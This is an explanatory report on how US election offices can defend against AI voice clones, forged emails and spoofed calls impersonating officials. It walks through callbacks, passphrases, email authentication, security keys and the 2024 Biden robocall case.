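# Protecting elections from AI impersonation of officials and voters

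## How election offices decide whom to trust

In the United States, state, county and municipal election offices register voters and run elections. Much of their work begins with a request, such as a voter asking for a mail ballot, a supplier sending a software update, or a state official phoning with a new instruction. Staff must decide whether the person is genuine and whether to act on the request, and close to an election they must decide quickly. Impersonators, who act or speak as another person or office without authority, exploit that decision. Impersonation is older than AI, and Russian military intelligence posed as an election vendor in 2016. Software has since made it easier, and almost anyone can now copy an official's voice from a short recording, forge a plausible notice, or turn one complaint into a thousand differently worded ones.

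### Who runs elections

States mostly make the rules for elections and localities mostly carry them out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The State and Local Role in Election Administration*. Each state has a chief election official, usually the secretary of state. McLaughlin and Handy (2026) explain in *The HR of Democracy* that counties run elections in most of the country, while cities, towns and townships run them in Michigan, Wisconsin and most of New England.

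Counts of local election offices differ. The Election Assistance Commission, the federal agency that advises them, counts more than 10,000 election jurisdictions in *Who is in charge of elections in my state?* (2025). The smallest have a few hundred registered voters and the largest more than five million. In *Today's Election Administration Landscape*, Gronke, Manson and colleagues (2025) count about 8,000 local officials, one for each of 3,007 counties and nearly 5,000 more in towns and cities.

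Authority over elections can be split even within one county. McLaughlin and Handy found that in Alabama, the probate judge oversees Election Day, the circuit clerk usually handles absentee voting, a board of registrars enters voter registrations, and the sheriff looks after ballot security. A polling-place worker there may get genuine instructions from any of several offices, so a call from an unfamiliar one might not seem odd.

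Most election offices have very few staff. The newest detailed staffing figures come from a survey by the Elections & Voting Information Center (EVIC), a research centre in Oregon, between August and October 2024. About a fifth of the local officials approached responded, 659 in all. In the full results, which EVIC (2025) weighted to match the national mix of jurisdictions, the median office has two permanent staff, and 65% have one to three. The hours below are the most that the chief official spends on election work in a week.

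| Registered voters | Share of jurisdictions | Median permanent staff | Median weekly hours, off season | Median weekly hours, at peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5,000 | 57% | 1 | 2 | 20 |
| 5,001 to 25,000 | 27% | 3 | 10 | 40 |
| 25,001 to 100,000 | 11% | 5 | 30 | 60 |
| More than 100,000 | 5% | 12 | 40 | 60 |

A one-person office has an advantage against impostors because the clerk may know the county staff and many of the voters personally. But nobody else is there to question a strange request or approve a risky one.

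Larger offices have the reverse problem just before an election. McLaughlin and Handy's team visited election offices in 30 jurisdictions during the 2024 presidential election. In Mercer County, Pennsylvania, which has about 70,000 registered voters, the organization chart lists a handful of full-time posts. In the weeks before an election, the office adds temporary workers, employees borrowed from other county departments and even volunteers from the political parties. Offices also rely on poll workers, and the Election Assistance Commission (2025) counted more than 770,000 of them nationwide in the 2024 general election. A temporary worker who started in September may never have heard the director speak and has little sense of what the director would ask for.

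### Who makes demands, and what follows

A state official or county director can tell staff to change a procedure, send a file or reset a password. Staff have good reason to comply quickly because the law sets most election deadlines.

Vendors supply voting machines, registration software and printed ballots. A message from one may lead staff to open an attachment, install an update or pay an invoice. Russian hackers exploited this in 2016, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Election Security* (2023) from the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York. After attacking a vendor, they created email addresses that looked like the company's and sent infected messages to 122 local election officials. The FBI later confirmed that they had breached two county election departments. In one, Washington County in Florida, they reached voter files, though no evidence has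 emerged that they altered any.

Voters make by far the most requests, whether to register, change their address, or get a mail ballot or a replacement. Election offices processed 103 million registration transactions for the 2024 cycle, according to the Election Assistance Commission's *Election Administration and Voting Survey 2024 Comprehensive Report* (2025). One successful false request can send a ballot to the wrong address or leave a voter at the wrong polling place.

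A voter challenge is a formal claim, often by a private citizen, that someone else who is registered to vote is not eligible. Depending on the state, a challenge can require the election office to write to the voter, hold a hearing, set a ballot aside or cancel a registration. Challengers have a legitimate interest in correcting the rolls, which lag behind when people die or move. Election offices also check the rolls themselves, and sent 40 million notices in the 2024 cycle to confirm voters' details.

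Public records requests are legal demands for government documents under a state open-records law. Journalists, parties and citizens use them to check how an office does its job. The office must search for the documents, black out private information and hand over the rest, generally whatever the requester's motive.

An election office can be more suspicious of some of these people than of others. A clerk who hangs up on a doubtful vendor loses a few minutes, but turning away a genuine voter may keep that person from voting, and ignoring a lawful records request breaks the law. The law also often sets how much proof the office may ask of voters, challengers and requesters, so staff cannot impose a stricter test when they are suspicious.

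### Five things a safeguard can check

Offices already have defences against false requests, from spam filters to signature files. The useful question to ask of any of them is what it checks. There are five answers, each with an everyday example:

- How a message looks or sounds: a clerk deletes an email from "the county treasurer" because it is full of spelling mistakes.
- The channel it came by: a clerk who gets a call from the voting-machine company hangs up and rings the number in the contract. Confirming a request by a separate route like this is a second-channel check.
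- The sender's identity: an employee who logs in to the voter database enters a password and then taps a security key that the office issued.
- The evidence for a claim: a registrar who hears that a voter has died looks for the death record before cancelling the registration.
- Nothing, at least at the time: a poll worker who cannot find a name on the roll gives the person a provisional ballot, and the office decides later whether to count it. Delay, review and reversal limit the damage if the person was wrong or lying.

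Imitation affects some of these categories more than others. Better forgeries weaken any judgement based on look or sound, but they do not change who answers the phone at the vendor's listed number or whether a death record exists. Some safeguards belong to one category in principle and another in practice. For example, comparing the signature on a ballot envelope with the one on file is an identity check, but staff do it by looking at the shape of the handwriting.

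The effort needed to write many distinct letters also used to protect election offices, although nobody designed it as a safeguard. Writing five hundred took a person weeks, so few people tried.

### Pressure since 2020

Many offices were already under strain when they began to face these questions with AI. After the 2020 presidential election, false claims of fraud brought them threats, suspicion and extra work. In EVIC's surveys, the share of local officials satisfied with their jobs fell from 91% in 2020 to 77% in 2024. Asked how they had responded to threats and harassment, 42% reported changing policies and procedures and 30% reported reducing contact with the public. Threats have continued. In the Brennan Center's *Survey Finds Election Officials Remain Concerned About Safety, Lack of Government Support* (2026), 32% of 834 local officials said somebody had threatened, harassed or abused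 them because of their work, down from 38% a year earlier.

Nearly 41% of the chief local officials who ran the 2024 election had not held the post in 2020, compared with turnover of about 28% in 2004, according to an analysis by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington research group, summarised in States Newsroom's *Turnover among election officials reaches new high, report finds* (2025). In large jurisdictions the rate rose from 31% in 2018 to nearly 46%. *Turning the Tide on Turnover*, by the political reform group Issue One, covers the 11 western states up to November 2025 and reports that half of the counties had lost a chief election official since the 2020 vote. About three-quarters of the departures were voluntary. Cochise County, Arizona, had five elections directors in two and a half years, so its staff had many voices to learn.

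The loss of experience is smaller than those rates suggest. Gronke and colleagues point out that replacements tend to come from within the field. The typical chief official has spent seven years in the current post and eleven in election work overall. Of the chief officials who ran the 2024 election, 60% had already overseen a presidential election in the same jurisdiction.

Election offices also had more work. Activists used software to file voter challenges in bulk, and 64% of officials told EVIC in 2024 that records requests took more of their time than four years earlier. By early 2026, after the federal government cut back its election security help, 63% of officials in the Brennan Center's survey worried that AI would make their jobs harder or more dangerous.

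### The claim that AI amplifies old risks

The standard official account of what AI means for election offices is a four-page fact sheet on generative AI, software that learns statistical patterns from existing text, sound or images and uses them to produce new material. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helped states and counties secure their elections, published it on 18 January 2024.

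A voice clone is synthetic speech that sounds like a particular person. Developers train a model on recordings of many speakers until it can turn any typed sentence into natural speech. A short sample of one person's voice then sets the accent, pitch and rhythm. The Brennan Center reported that by 2023 a clip of under 30 seconds was enough, and election officials supply such clips whenever they explain procedures or results in public. Voice clones are one kind of deepfake, a term for any AI-made or AI-altered audio, video or image that shows people saying or doing something they did not.

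For the 2024 cycle, CISA (2024) wrote, these capabilities "will likely not introduce new risks, but they may amplify existing risks". Attackers would do familiar things faster, more skilfully and for less money. The agency gave examples for four kinds of target: false information about when and where to vote, cloned voices of office staff used to extract sensitive information, compromising deepfakes of officials, and fake videos of vendors casting doubt on their own equipment. It also foresaw scripted calls from non-existent voters tying up an office's phone lines. The practical conclusion was reassuring. Many of the right defences, in CISA's view, were ones that experts had recommended for years and that offices might already have. The agency sorted them into four groups:

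- Against phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up information or access), offices should require a second proof at login, preferably of a kind that a fake website cannot capture, and adopt email authentication, which lets the receiving system test whether a message really came from the domain it shows.
- Against impersonation and harassment, officials should limit the personal images, recordings and details they leave online. Staff should confirm requests for sensitive information by a second channel, even requests from colleagues, and agree a passphrase, a secret phrase that they change regularly and use to prove who they are on a call.
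- Against more AI-made content than staff can answer, offices should use a .gov web address, publish answers to common questions early and build relations with local media. They should also put human checks, tests such as a CAPTCHA that are meant to tell a person from a program, on web forms and records requests.
- Against foreign influence and disinformation, offices should consider marking their files with provenance, verifiable information about who made a file and whether anyone has changed it, and should train staff to respond to suspected fakes.

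Judged against the five kinds of check, CISA's advice is mostly sound. Hardly any of it asks staff to rely on what they see and hear. Second-channel checks and email authentication test the channel, while passphrases and stronger logins test identity. But CISA did not mention voter challenges, and none of its measures concerns the evidence behind a claim. Its one technical control for floods of records requests was the human check, which can at best establish that a person pressed the button. A person may lawfully send a request that AI wrote. The agency also told offices to keep reviewing their human checks as AI improved, so it expected those checks to become less effective.

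Other officials and experts broadly agreed. In Government Executive's *AI is creating 'more sophisticated' but not unprecedented election threats* (2024), Homeland Security official Iranga Kahangama said the threat was not necessarily new but would require officials to be "a little bit faster". In a Brennan Center interview, MIT computer scientist Ron Rivest called generative AI "really an amplifier" because it gives an adversary more high-quality output for less effort.

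CISA's reassurance depends on whether old defences still work, even against risks that are not new. Phone impersonation is an old risk, but if an office's only protection was that the staff knew the director's voice, a good clone defeats it completely, so "amplification" understates the change. Volume can also defeat a safeguard, since a clerk working alone may cope with ten doubtful letters a month but not with a thousand. CISA's claim therefore holds for a given safeguard only if the same check still separates genuine from false requests when imitation takes almost no money or effort, and if the office's existing staff can still carry it out. CISA's forecast covered only the 2024 cycle, so it gives no assurance about later elections.

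## Cloned voices and forged messages sent to election staff

A hypothetical phone call can test CISA's claim that familiar defences still work. Late on the afternoon before an election, while other lines are ringing, a county clerk answers a caller who sounds exactly like the secretary of state. In one version, the caller orders two polling places to close an hour early because of a security threat. In another, the caller asks for the clerk's login to the voter registration database, supposedly to repair a fault before the polls open.

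The closing order and the request for a login need different defences. The clerk can carry out the order without giving the caller anything, so the only protection is for someone to discover in time that it is false. A login helps the caller only if it works from the caller's own computer, so a well-designed login system can stop that attack even if the clerk believes the caller.

### What impostors have tried so far

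Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a cloned-voice call to an election office, up to and including the November 2026 midterms. Such calls may still have happened, because an office might not recognise one or might prefer not to disclose it. The evidence comes from related attacks, which include forged emails to election staff and cloned voices used on or against other officials.

The email attacks are well documented. A few days before the 2016 presidential election, Russian hackers posing as an election vendor emailed 122 local officials. According to a National Security Agency report that the Brennan Center summarised, opening the attachment gave the hackers unlimited access to the computer, so they could install more malicious software, watch what the user did and copy documents.

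In October 2021, officials in at least nine states received emails made to look like invoices. Executive Gov, a government news site, reported that the emails came from compromised addresses and linked to websites that stole login details, and that their timing suggested coordination. The following March, the FBI warned election officials about the campaign in a notice that CISA publicised in *FBI Releases PIN on Phishing Campaign against U.S. Election Officials* (2022). In the most recent example, from April 2026, the Federal Voting Assistance Program's *Phishing Campaign Impersonating FVAP.gov* (2026) alerted election officials to fake newsletters sent in the name of the programme, which helps military and overseas citizens vote. The newsletters linked to sites that harvested information or offered unauthorised software.

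Attackers have also used cloned voices against more senior people. In May 2025 the FBI warned that impostors had been sending texts and AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior US officials since April. Many targets were current or former senior federal or state officials. The impostors built rapport, then sent a link that was supposed to move the conversation to another messaging app but instead gave them access to the target's account. They could then use that account to approach the target's colleagues.

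By December the FBI had traced the activity back to 2023. Its *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) lists senior state government officials among the people impersonated, which brings the scheme close to the clerk's situation. The impostors asked for authentication codes, copies of passports, wire transfers and introductions to the victim's associates.

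In the best-known case, somebody opened an account on the messaging app Signal in June 2025 under a display name that looked like Secretary of State Marco Rubio's government email address. CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows* describes a cable reporting that the impostor contacted at least five people: three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. At least two of them received voicemails. According to the cable, the impostor probably wanted access to information or accounts.

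In October 2026, scammers left a resident of Osceola County, Florida, a voicemail in the cloned voice of Steve Moser, who works for the county sheriff. *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice* (Cole, 2026) called Moser the sheriff, but quoted the actual sheriff, Chris Blackmon, as saying that the scammers had also used Moser's picture. Local reporting described Moser as a captain and said the call was about a fake arrest warrant. *AI scammers clone deputies' voices to demand money from Osceola County residents* (Lindsay, 2026) described the voice as a real deputy's and the aim as money. The victims were members of the public, not election staff, so the case shows only that criminals now find it worthwhile to copy a county officer's voice.

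Federal agencies expected more such impersonation around the midterms. In mid-October, the FBI's *Scammers Exploit 2026 U.S. Midterm Election to Perpetrate Multiple Fraud Schemes* (2026) warned the public about realistic AI voices and messages impersonating government bodies and trusted contacts. A day later, the FBI and CISA warned election administrators about AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *FBI, CISA Warn of AI Cyber Threats Ahead of US Midterms* (2026).

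Several of these impostors left recorded messages. A voicemail is easier to handle than the live call in the scenario because the clerk has time to think and call somebody else. A live caller can answer objections and keep the clerk on the line.

### Caller ID and the sound of the voice

Caller ID displays whatever number the calling side supplies, so a caller with the right software can show someone else's. If that number is in an election clerk's contacts, the phone also displays the saved name, which makes the fake more convincing. *Boone County Sheriff's Office warns residents after AI swatting call* (Patton, 2026) describes such a call to a resident of Boone County, Missouri, in July 2026. The screen showed the name and number of the resident's daughter. The caller allegedly had her voice too, and claimed that somebody had kidnapped her at gunpoint. Another voice then demanded money.

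Caller ID authentication lets a phone company digitally sign a call to vouch for the number shown. This helps with false numbers but does not establish who is speaking. Although an unfamiliar number gives a clerk reason to be suspicious, a familiar one proves very little about who is calling. In a busy office, people tend to trust a familiar number anyway, because checking the name on the screen is the quickest way to decide who the caller is.

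*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2024) measured how well listeners can tell a cloned voice from a real one. The researchers cloned the voices of 220 Americans from two short recordings each, using the same cheap commercial service that was behind the fake Biden calls to New Hampshire voters in January 2024. They then ran two listening tests with 604 people.

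In one test, 304 listeners judged whether the two clips in each pair had the same speaker. Nobody had told them that some of the voices were artificial. The typical (median) listener answered "same" every time when both clips were real and came from one person, 83% of the time when one clip was a clone of the speaker in the other, and 11% of the time when the clips came from two people with similar voices.

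In the other test, 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A clerk who was equally accurate and hung up on every voice that sounded artificial would reject about a third of genuine callers and still believe about two in five clones.

These figures do not apply exactly to an election office. The listeners did not know the speakers, and a deputy who has worked with the county director for ten years might notice a wrong word or an odd pause. Few county clerks know the secretary of state that well, though. The listeners were also giving the voices their full attention, and the researchers expected people in ordinary life to do worse.

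In a 2023 study covered by the science magazine Nautilus, fake voices fooled listeners about 27% of the time in both English and Mandarin. Playing people examples of fake voices beforehand improved their detection by less than four percentage points, and replaying the clips did not help. Queen Mary University of London's *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices* describes a later study in which people compared human recordings with two kinds of synthetic speech. Clones of real people sounded just as realistic as the recordings.

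Barrington and colleagues suggest asking open-ended questions to keep the caller talking. Their listeners judged longer clips more accurately. In a small follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 57% for scripted speech and 77% for spontaneous speech, but the difference was not statistically significant. Questions may be more useful for testing what the caller knows. When a caller with a cloned voice approached a Ferrari executive in 2024, the executive stopped the attack by asking a question, according to ITPro's *The FBI says hackers are using AI voice clones*. For this to work, the answer has to be private, and AI tools make it easy to gather whatever an official has put online, such as a pet's name.

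Part of the FBI's advice is weak. In its 2025 warnings, the bureau tells people to listen closely to tone and word choice, but acknowledges in the same sentence that a cloned voice and a real one "can sound nearly identical". Its other suggestion, to find a number independently and call it, is much stronger.

Barrington and colleagues say that forensic tools outperform people at some of the judgments needed to detect a cloned voice, but typically examine a recording after the event. By then, the polling place may have closed. Detecting clones during a live call would require software in the phone or the network, which would raise privacy problems. Detectors also learn from examples of known voice generators, so a new generator or a poor phone line can lower their accuracy.

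Even a good detector would raise mostly false alarms, because cloned calls are rare. Suppose a state election office takes 2,000 calls in the last week, one of them cloned. Software that catches 95% of clones and wrongly flags 2% of real callers would raise about 40 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 40 would be right. Staff would soon learn to ignore it. An office should ask for test results from real phone calls before it buys such a tool, and should treat an alarm as a reason to call back.

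### Passphrases and calling back

A passphrase is a shared secret, so an attacker can't learn it from recordings of the secretary of state. CISA recommended using one, especially during active voting periods. The Brennan Center's *How Election Officials Can Mitigate AI Threats to the 2024 Election* (2024), a checklist of the steps most achievable before that November, also advised offices to establish code words or a second channel before staff share sensitive information by phone or online.

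The passphrase fails in practice because of how people use it:

- The clerk gives it away. An impostor asks, "What's this week's phrase?", and a flustered temporary worker answers. The person who made the call should always say the phrase, and the person who answered should never say it first.
- Too many people know it. If one phrase serves a state office and a hundred counties, then hundreds of staff have it, and somebody will write it in an email. A separate phrase for each county limits the damage from a leak.
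- The real official has forgotten it. This will happen, and if staff wave the secretary through once, they will do it again for an impostor. A missed phrase should lead straight to a call back.
- Nobody likes to challenge the boss. A clerk may feel that asking the state's chief election official for a password is insulting, and impostors rely on that.

Passphrases suit a small group that talks often, such as a county director and a dozen staff. Between a county and the state, where calls from senior officials are rare and people change jobs, calling back is more dependable.

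To verify an order by calling back, the clerk hangs up, calls the secretary's office at a number from a list made in advance, and asks whoever answers whether the order is genuine. This check doesn't depend on the caller's voice or the number on the screen. To defeat it, an impostor would have to intercept calls to the state office or have an accomplice inside it. AI does not make either much easier, so the second-channel check still works well against cloned voices.

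Calling back to verify a request depends on having a current contact list, and high turnover among officials puts the numbers out of date. A clerk without a current number will use the one the caller offers ("I'm not at my desk, use my cell") or search online, where an impostor may have set up a fake page. The list should be on paper as well as on screen, with two contacts for each office, and someone should call every number a few weeks before the election.

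An impostor can also attack the second channel. If criminals have taken over the secretary's mobile account, a call to that mobile reaches them. The clerk should therefore ring a staffed office line, and should not confirm a request through the channel it came in on. A reply in the same Signal chat shows only that it came from the same account. The FBI similarly advises people who get a message from someone they know on a new number or app to check the new details through a route they have already confirmed.

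On election eve, a clerk's call to the state office to verify a request will most often fail because the line is busy. Attackers could cause this by tying up the state's lines with the fake voter calls that CISA foresaw while someone else calls the clerk. Counties and the state can prepare by agreeing on an unpublished number that a named person answers on election eve and election day. The clerk's office also needs a rule for when nobody answers. For a request to close polling places early, the safe rule is to change nothing until someone at the state confirms it, since voters already have the correct hours.

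### Written confirmation and a second person

When a caller gives a clerk an order, written confirmation is useful only if it arrives by a route an impostor does not control, such as a page for official directives that counties reach with their own login. Asking for the order in writing slows the caller down and leaves a record, and a genuine official should have no trouble providing it. But an impostor can follow the call with an email that has the state seal and the right signature block, a forgery that AI has made almost free to produce. The clerk then has two messages that seem to support each other but came from the same person.

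When a clerk is told to close the polls early, a better question is what legal authority the secretary is relying on. State law governs polling hours, and a judge who changes them issues a court order, so the clerk can call the court or the county attorney to ask whether one exists. This check would also catch a genuine official who was mistaken about the law. It takes longer than a call back, though, and the court may not answer after five o'clock.

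Banks and other organisations often require a second person to approve a risky action, so that the decision also involves someone who has not been pressured by a persuasive caller. Many election offices have too few staff to apply this rule reliably. The Brennan Center reported in 2023 that nearly half of offices had at most one full-time employee and nearly a third had none. Even an office with a second person may not be able to reach them on election eve, when they may be out transporting ballot boxes.

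Extra staff are not enough by themselves either. In February 2026, a private bank transferred $108 million after criminals cloned the voice of a law firm's managing partner, according to Cole. The second person must check independently, because a colleague who relies on the clerk's account of what "the secretary" said has only approved that account. The second person should therefore make the call back. A one-person office can arrange for the neighbouring county's clerk or its own county attorney to fill this role. For actions inside a computer system, such as exporting the whole voter file, the software can require two people to log in and approve.

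### What email authentication checks

The same impostor could send the order by email, where computers do much of the checking. The email authentication that CISA recommended combines three standards, SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Each relies on the domain name system, the internet's public directory, where the owner of a domain (the part of an email address after the @ sign) can publish information that any mail server can read. A server that receives an email appearing to come from the secretary of state's domain can therefore look up what the domain's owner has published.

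1. Sender Policy Framework (SPF) concerns the server that sent the message. The state publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. The county's mail server reads the return address, a technical field that people rarely see, looks up the list for that domain, and checks whether the sending server is on it.
2. DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) concerns the message itself. The state's server adds a digital signature that covers the text and selected headers, using a secret key. The county's server fetches the matching public key from the directory and tests the signature. If it is valid, somebody with access to the state's signing system sent the message, and nobody has altered the signed parts since.
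3. Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance (DMARC) concerns the address that the clerk actually sees. A message can pass SPF or DKIM for one domain while showing a different one in the "From" line. DMARC requires at least one of those tests to have passed for a domain that matches the "From" line. The state also publishes an instruction for messages that fail: deliver them anyway, treat them as suspicious, or reject them.

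Many organisations first set DMARC to "deliver anyway", which sends them reports about forgeries without blocking any. If a state never changes that setting, counties may still receive the forged messages.

With a "reject" policy, the three standards are a strong defence against a criminal who puts the state's exact address on a message sent from somewhere else. AI does not weaken this defence, because none of the tests involves reading the message. But the tests only establish which domain is responsible for a message, and an attacker has other ways to send a convincing email.

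| How the attacker sends the message | Result of the tests | What can still catch it |
|---|---|---|
| State's exact address, from the attacker's server | Fails, and a "reject" policy blocks it | The tests are enough |
| Lookalike domain that the attacker registered | Passes | A filter that flags unknown or newly registered domains, or a call back |
| Free webmail account with the secretary's name as the display name | Passes | Reading the full address, or a call back |
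| The secretary's real account, after a hijack | Passes | A call back |

A lookalike domain passes email authentication because the attacker owns it. Someone who registers the state's name followed by "elections" and ".com" can publish a correct server list, sign every message and set a strict DMARC policy. The tests then confirm that the mail came from that domain, and the clerk has to notice that it is the wrong one, often on a phone that shows only the sender's name. In January 2026, people registered about 1,300 domains containing "election" and 2,957 containing "vote", according to a count by the security company Check Point reported in PBS News' *Why a surge of election-related websites could spell rising cyber threats* (2026). Campaigns and civic groups also use such names, so a filter cannot simply block them all.

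Messages from a hijacked account are even harder to detect, because they come from the right server with the right signature, and perhaps as replies in an existing conversation. The invoice emails of 2021 came from compromised addresses, so email authentication would have offered little protection. Messaging apps have the same weakness. In a March 2026 warning about attacks on their users, the FBI (2026) pointed out that genuine support staff do not ask for verification codes. Jamison (2026), in *FBI, CISA Issue Alert on Russian Phishing Campaign Targeting Messaging App Users*, reports that the bureau had linked the campaign to Russian intelligence by June. A county that coordinates election day in a group chat should assume that an intruder could be using a colleague's account.

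Staff used to cover part of this gap by reading carefully, because messages that got past the filters were often badly written. A language model can now write fluent messages in the style of a state directive and add real names and dates from the county's website. An office that has installed all three standards therefore still needs the call back for emails, and more often than before. It can reduce the number of calls by telling staff that an email alone never authorises a change of bank details, an unscheduled software update or a new voting procedure.

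### Logins that a fooled clerk cannot hand over

In the second version of the call, the impostor tries to get the clerk's login. Many offices have added a one-time code that arrives by text or appears in an app. The Brennan Center argued in 2023 that an attacker with a stolen password would then also need the worker's phone, but a caller who persuades the clerk to read out the code does not need it. A fake login page can collect the same information without a call. The clerk types in the password and the code, and the attacker's software enters both on the real site before the code expires.

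CISA singled out FIDO authentication, named after the Fast Identity Online standards, as a login method that resists this. It uses a small security key that plugs into the computer, or equivalent hardware inside a phone or laptop. The process has four steps:

1. When the clerk first sets up the key on the voter database's website, the key creates a pair of linked numbers for that site alone. It keeps the private number inside the device and gives the site the public one.
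2. At each login, the site sends a new random number as a challenge. The browser passes it to the key, along with the domain of the page that is actually open.
3. The key looks for a private number that belongs to that domain. If it has one, it waits for the clerk to touch it and then signs the challenge.
4. The site uses the public number to check that the signature is genuine and that it answers the challenge just sent.

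Suppose the clerk believes the caller and opens a perfect copy of the database's login page. The browser sends the copy's domain to the key, which has nothing registered for that domain, so the login fails. Passing along a challenge from the real site does not help the attacker, because the browser still sends the domain of the page the clerk has open. The clerk also has no code to read out over the phone and does not know the private number, which never appears on a screen.

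This is the only control in the scenario that works even if the clerk suspects nothing, so it may be the best value for a small, hurried office. Passwords stolen through the 2021 invoice emails would not have been enough to get into an account protected this way.

Attackers can still get around login protections. The Rubio cable described a separate campaign, linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service, in which somebody posing as a State Department official invited people to a meeting and tried to get them to connect an outside application to their Gmail accounts. The victim logs in on the genuine site, then gives the attacker's application permission to read the mail. *FBI raises alarm over deceptive phishing campaign targeting prominent people* (Kapko, 2026) reports an FBI alert about a campaign that began in late 2025 and also tricked victims into granting long-term access to their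 accounts. The remedy is a setting that requires an administrator to approve new applications.

An impostor can also get around a security key by cloning the clerk's voice and calling the county's IT help desk, if the help desk will reset a login for anyone who says they have lost their key. The help desk should call staff back before resetting a login, just as staff should call back to verify a request from the secretary of state. Offices will need fewer resets if they keep a spare key for each person in a safe. Leaving on weaker backup methods, such as texted codes, recreates the vulnerability that security keys are meant to remove.

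The key also does not protect a computer that an attacker already controls. The infected attachments sent in 2016 ran on the recipient's own computer, where the attacker could wait for a normal login. And the key does not stop a clerk who has logged in securely from exporting the voter file and emailing it to someone posing as the secretary.

### Making the check routine

No office can call back to verify every request, especially on the eve of an election, but it can decide beforehand which requests always need a check, however familiar the person sounds. A workable list has four entries: changes to when, where or how people vote; requests for passwords, codes or system access; transfers of voter data; and new payment details. Other requests can go ahead as usual, so staff have to check only a small number of calls, and each check takes a few minutes if somebody answers.

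It is easier to remove the awkwardness of doubting a superior before the call than during it. The secretary of state can tell every county, in writing and well before the election, that clerks must hang up and call back on any such request and that nobody will be in trouble for doing so. Staff can then use a standard sentence: "I have to call you back on the office line, and that applies to everyone." They don't have to judge whether the voice is real, and a temporary worker can learn the sentence on the first day. A real official who set the rule will expect the callback, so an objection from the caller gives the clerk another reason to hang up.

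The state must help counties confirm orders quickly, because genuine orders also arrive late. A judge may extend voting hours in the middle of election day, and a county that takes three hours to confirm the order could turn voters away. The state should post each emergency directive on a login-protected page, tell counties where to find it, and keep the call-back line staffed until the polls close. It should also promise never to ask for a password or code by phone, so that clerks can refuse such requests without calling anyone.

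## Fake official calls to voters

A clerk who doubts a caller can call the state office back, but most voters have no list of trusted numbers, and many hear only a recording on an answering machine. They depend on phone companies to filter out false calls and on laws to deter them. Both protections failed in New Hampshire in January 2024, when a political consultant sent thousands of voters a recording in the cloned voice of President Joe Biden two days before the primary.

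### A cloned voice and a borrowed number

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the US phone network, reconstructed the scheme from emails, payment records and an interview with the consultant, Steve Kramer. Biden had not put his name on the New Hampshire ballot, so his supporters were asking Democrats to write it in. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer asked the company Voice Broadcasting on Friday 19 January to make automated calls that Sunday night.

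On Saturday morning Kramer emailed a script to an acquaintance, a New Orleans magician who knew how to use AI software. The magician sent back two versions of the recording just over an hour later, and Kramer's father paid him $150. Generating the audio reportedly cost $1 and took less than 20 minutes, according to the Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024).

The voice told listeners that Republicans were trying to draw Democrats and independents into their primary, and called this "a bunch of malarkey". Kramer chose the word because Biden was known for using it. The voice then said, "It's important that you save your vote for the November election." Voting in a primary does not prevent anyone from voting in November. The script contained no explicit claim that it did, and no false date or polling place, so much of the deception lay in the voice and in what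 listeners would infer.

Kramer wanted the caller ID to show a number belonging to somebody from the write-in campaign. He also wanted a New Hampshire area code, because people are more likely to answer a local call. In federal campaign finance filings, he found the number of the treasurer of a committee behind the campaign. CyberScoop's *Telecom behind AI-powered Biden robocall agrees to $1 million FCC fine* identified her as Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party. Her phone account was in her spouse's name, so that name could also appear on voters' screens. With Kramer's permission, Voice Broadcasting added a last line telling people to call the same number if they wanted no more calls.

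Kramer had asked for the calls to start at 6:15 on Sunday evening, and by 7:12 Voice Broadcasting had made 9,581 of them. At about 6:17, a man called Sullivan to return a "political call" that she had never made. She dismissed it, but ten more calls came from unfamiliar numbers by about eight o'clock. When she rang one back, a woman told her about a call from President Biden. Sullivan left her dinner, spent that evening and all of Monday correcting the message for as many people as she could reach, and reported it to the state attorney general.

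The calls were traceable, although Kramer had told the magician that they weren't because he had spoofed them, making a false number appear on the screen. The number misled voters, but each company in the chain knew which customer had given it the calls. The Industry Traceback Group, which phone companies run to find the source of suspicious calls, identified Lingo Telecom as the first phone company to carry many of Kramer's calls. Lingo named its customer, Life Corporation. Life named Voice Broadcasting, a company under the same ownership, whose client was Kramer.

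Life gave the FCC this information on 7 February, 17 days after the calls. On 6 February, two weeks after the primary, the FCC had ordered Lingo to stop carrying illegal robocalls (automated calls that play a recorded or artificial voice). It also told all other US phone companies that they could refuse Lingo's traffic if Lingo did not fix the problem within 48 hours. Kramer publicly admitted his part on 26 February, three days after the magician went to NBC News.

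### How phone companies sign a call

Phone companies already had a defence against false caller ID. Congress and the FCC had required them to adopt caller ID authentication on their internet-based networks by 30 June 2021. Like the signatures on email, it relies on a secret key and a matching public one. The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024), which set out its case against Lingo, describes how it works:

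1. The caller's phone company receives the call, along with the number that the caller wants to display.
2. The company considers what it knows about its customer and the customer's right to that number, and picks an attestation level: A, B or C.
3. It adds the number and the level to the data that sets up the call, and signs them. A digital certificate, issued under an industry governance body, identifies the company that signed.
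4. Any companies in between pass the signed data along with the call.
5. The recipient's phone company checks the signature. It then uses the level, together with other information, to protect its subscribers, for example by blocking the call or labelling it as suspicious.

| Level | Did the signing company originate the call? | Does it know the customer? | Has it verified the customer's right to the number? |
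|---|---|---|---|
| A (full) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B (partial) | Yes | Yes | No |
| C (gateway) | No, it let the call in from elsewhere, such as abroad | No | No |

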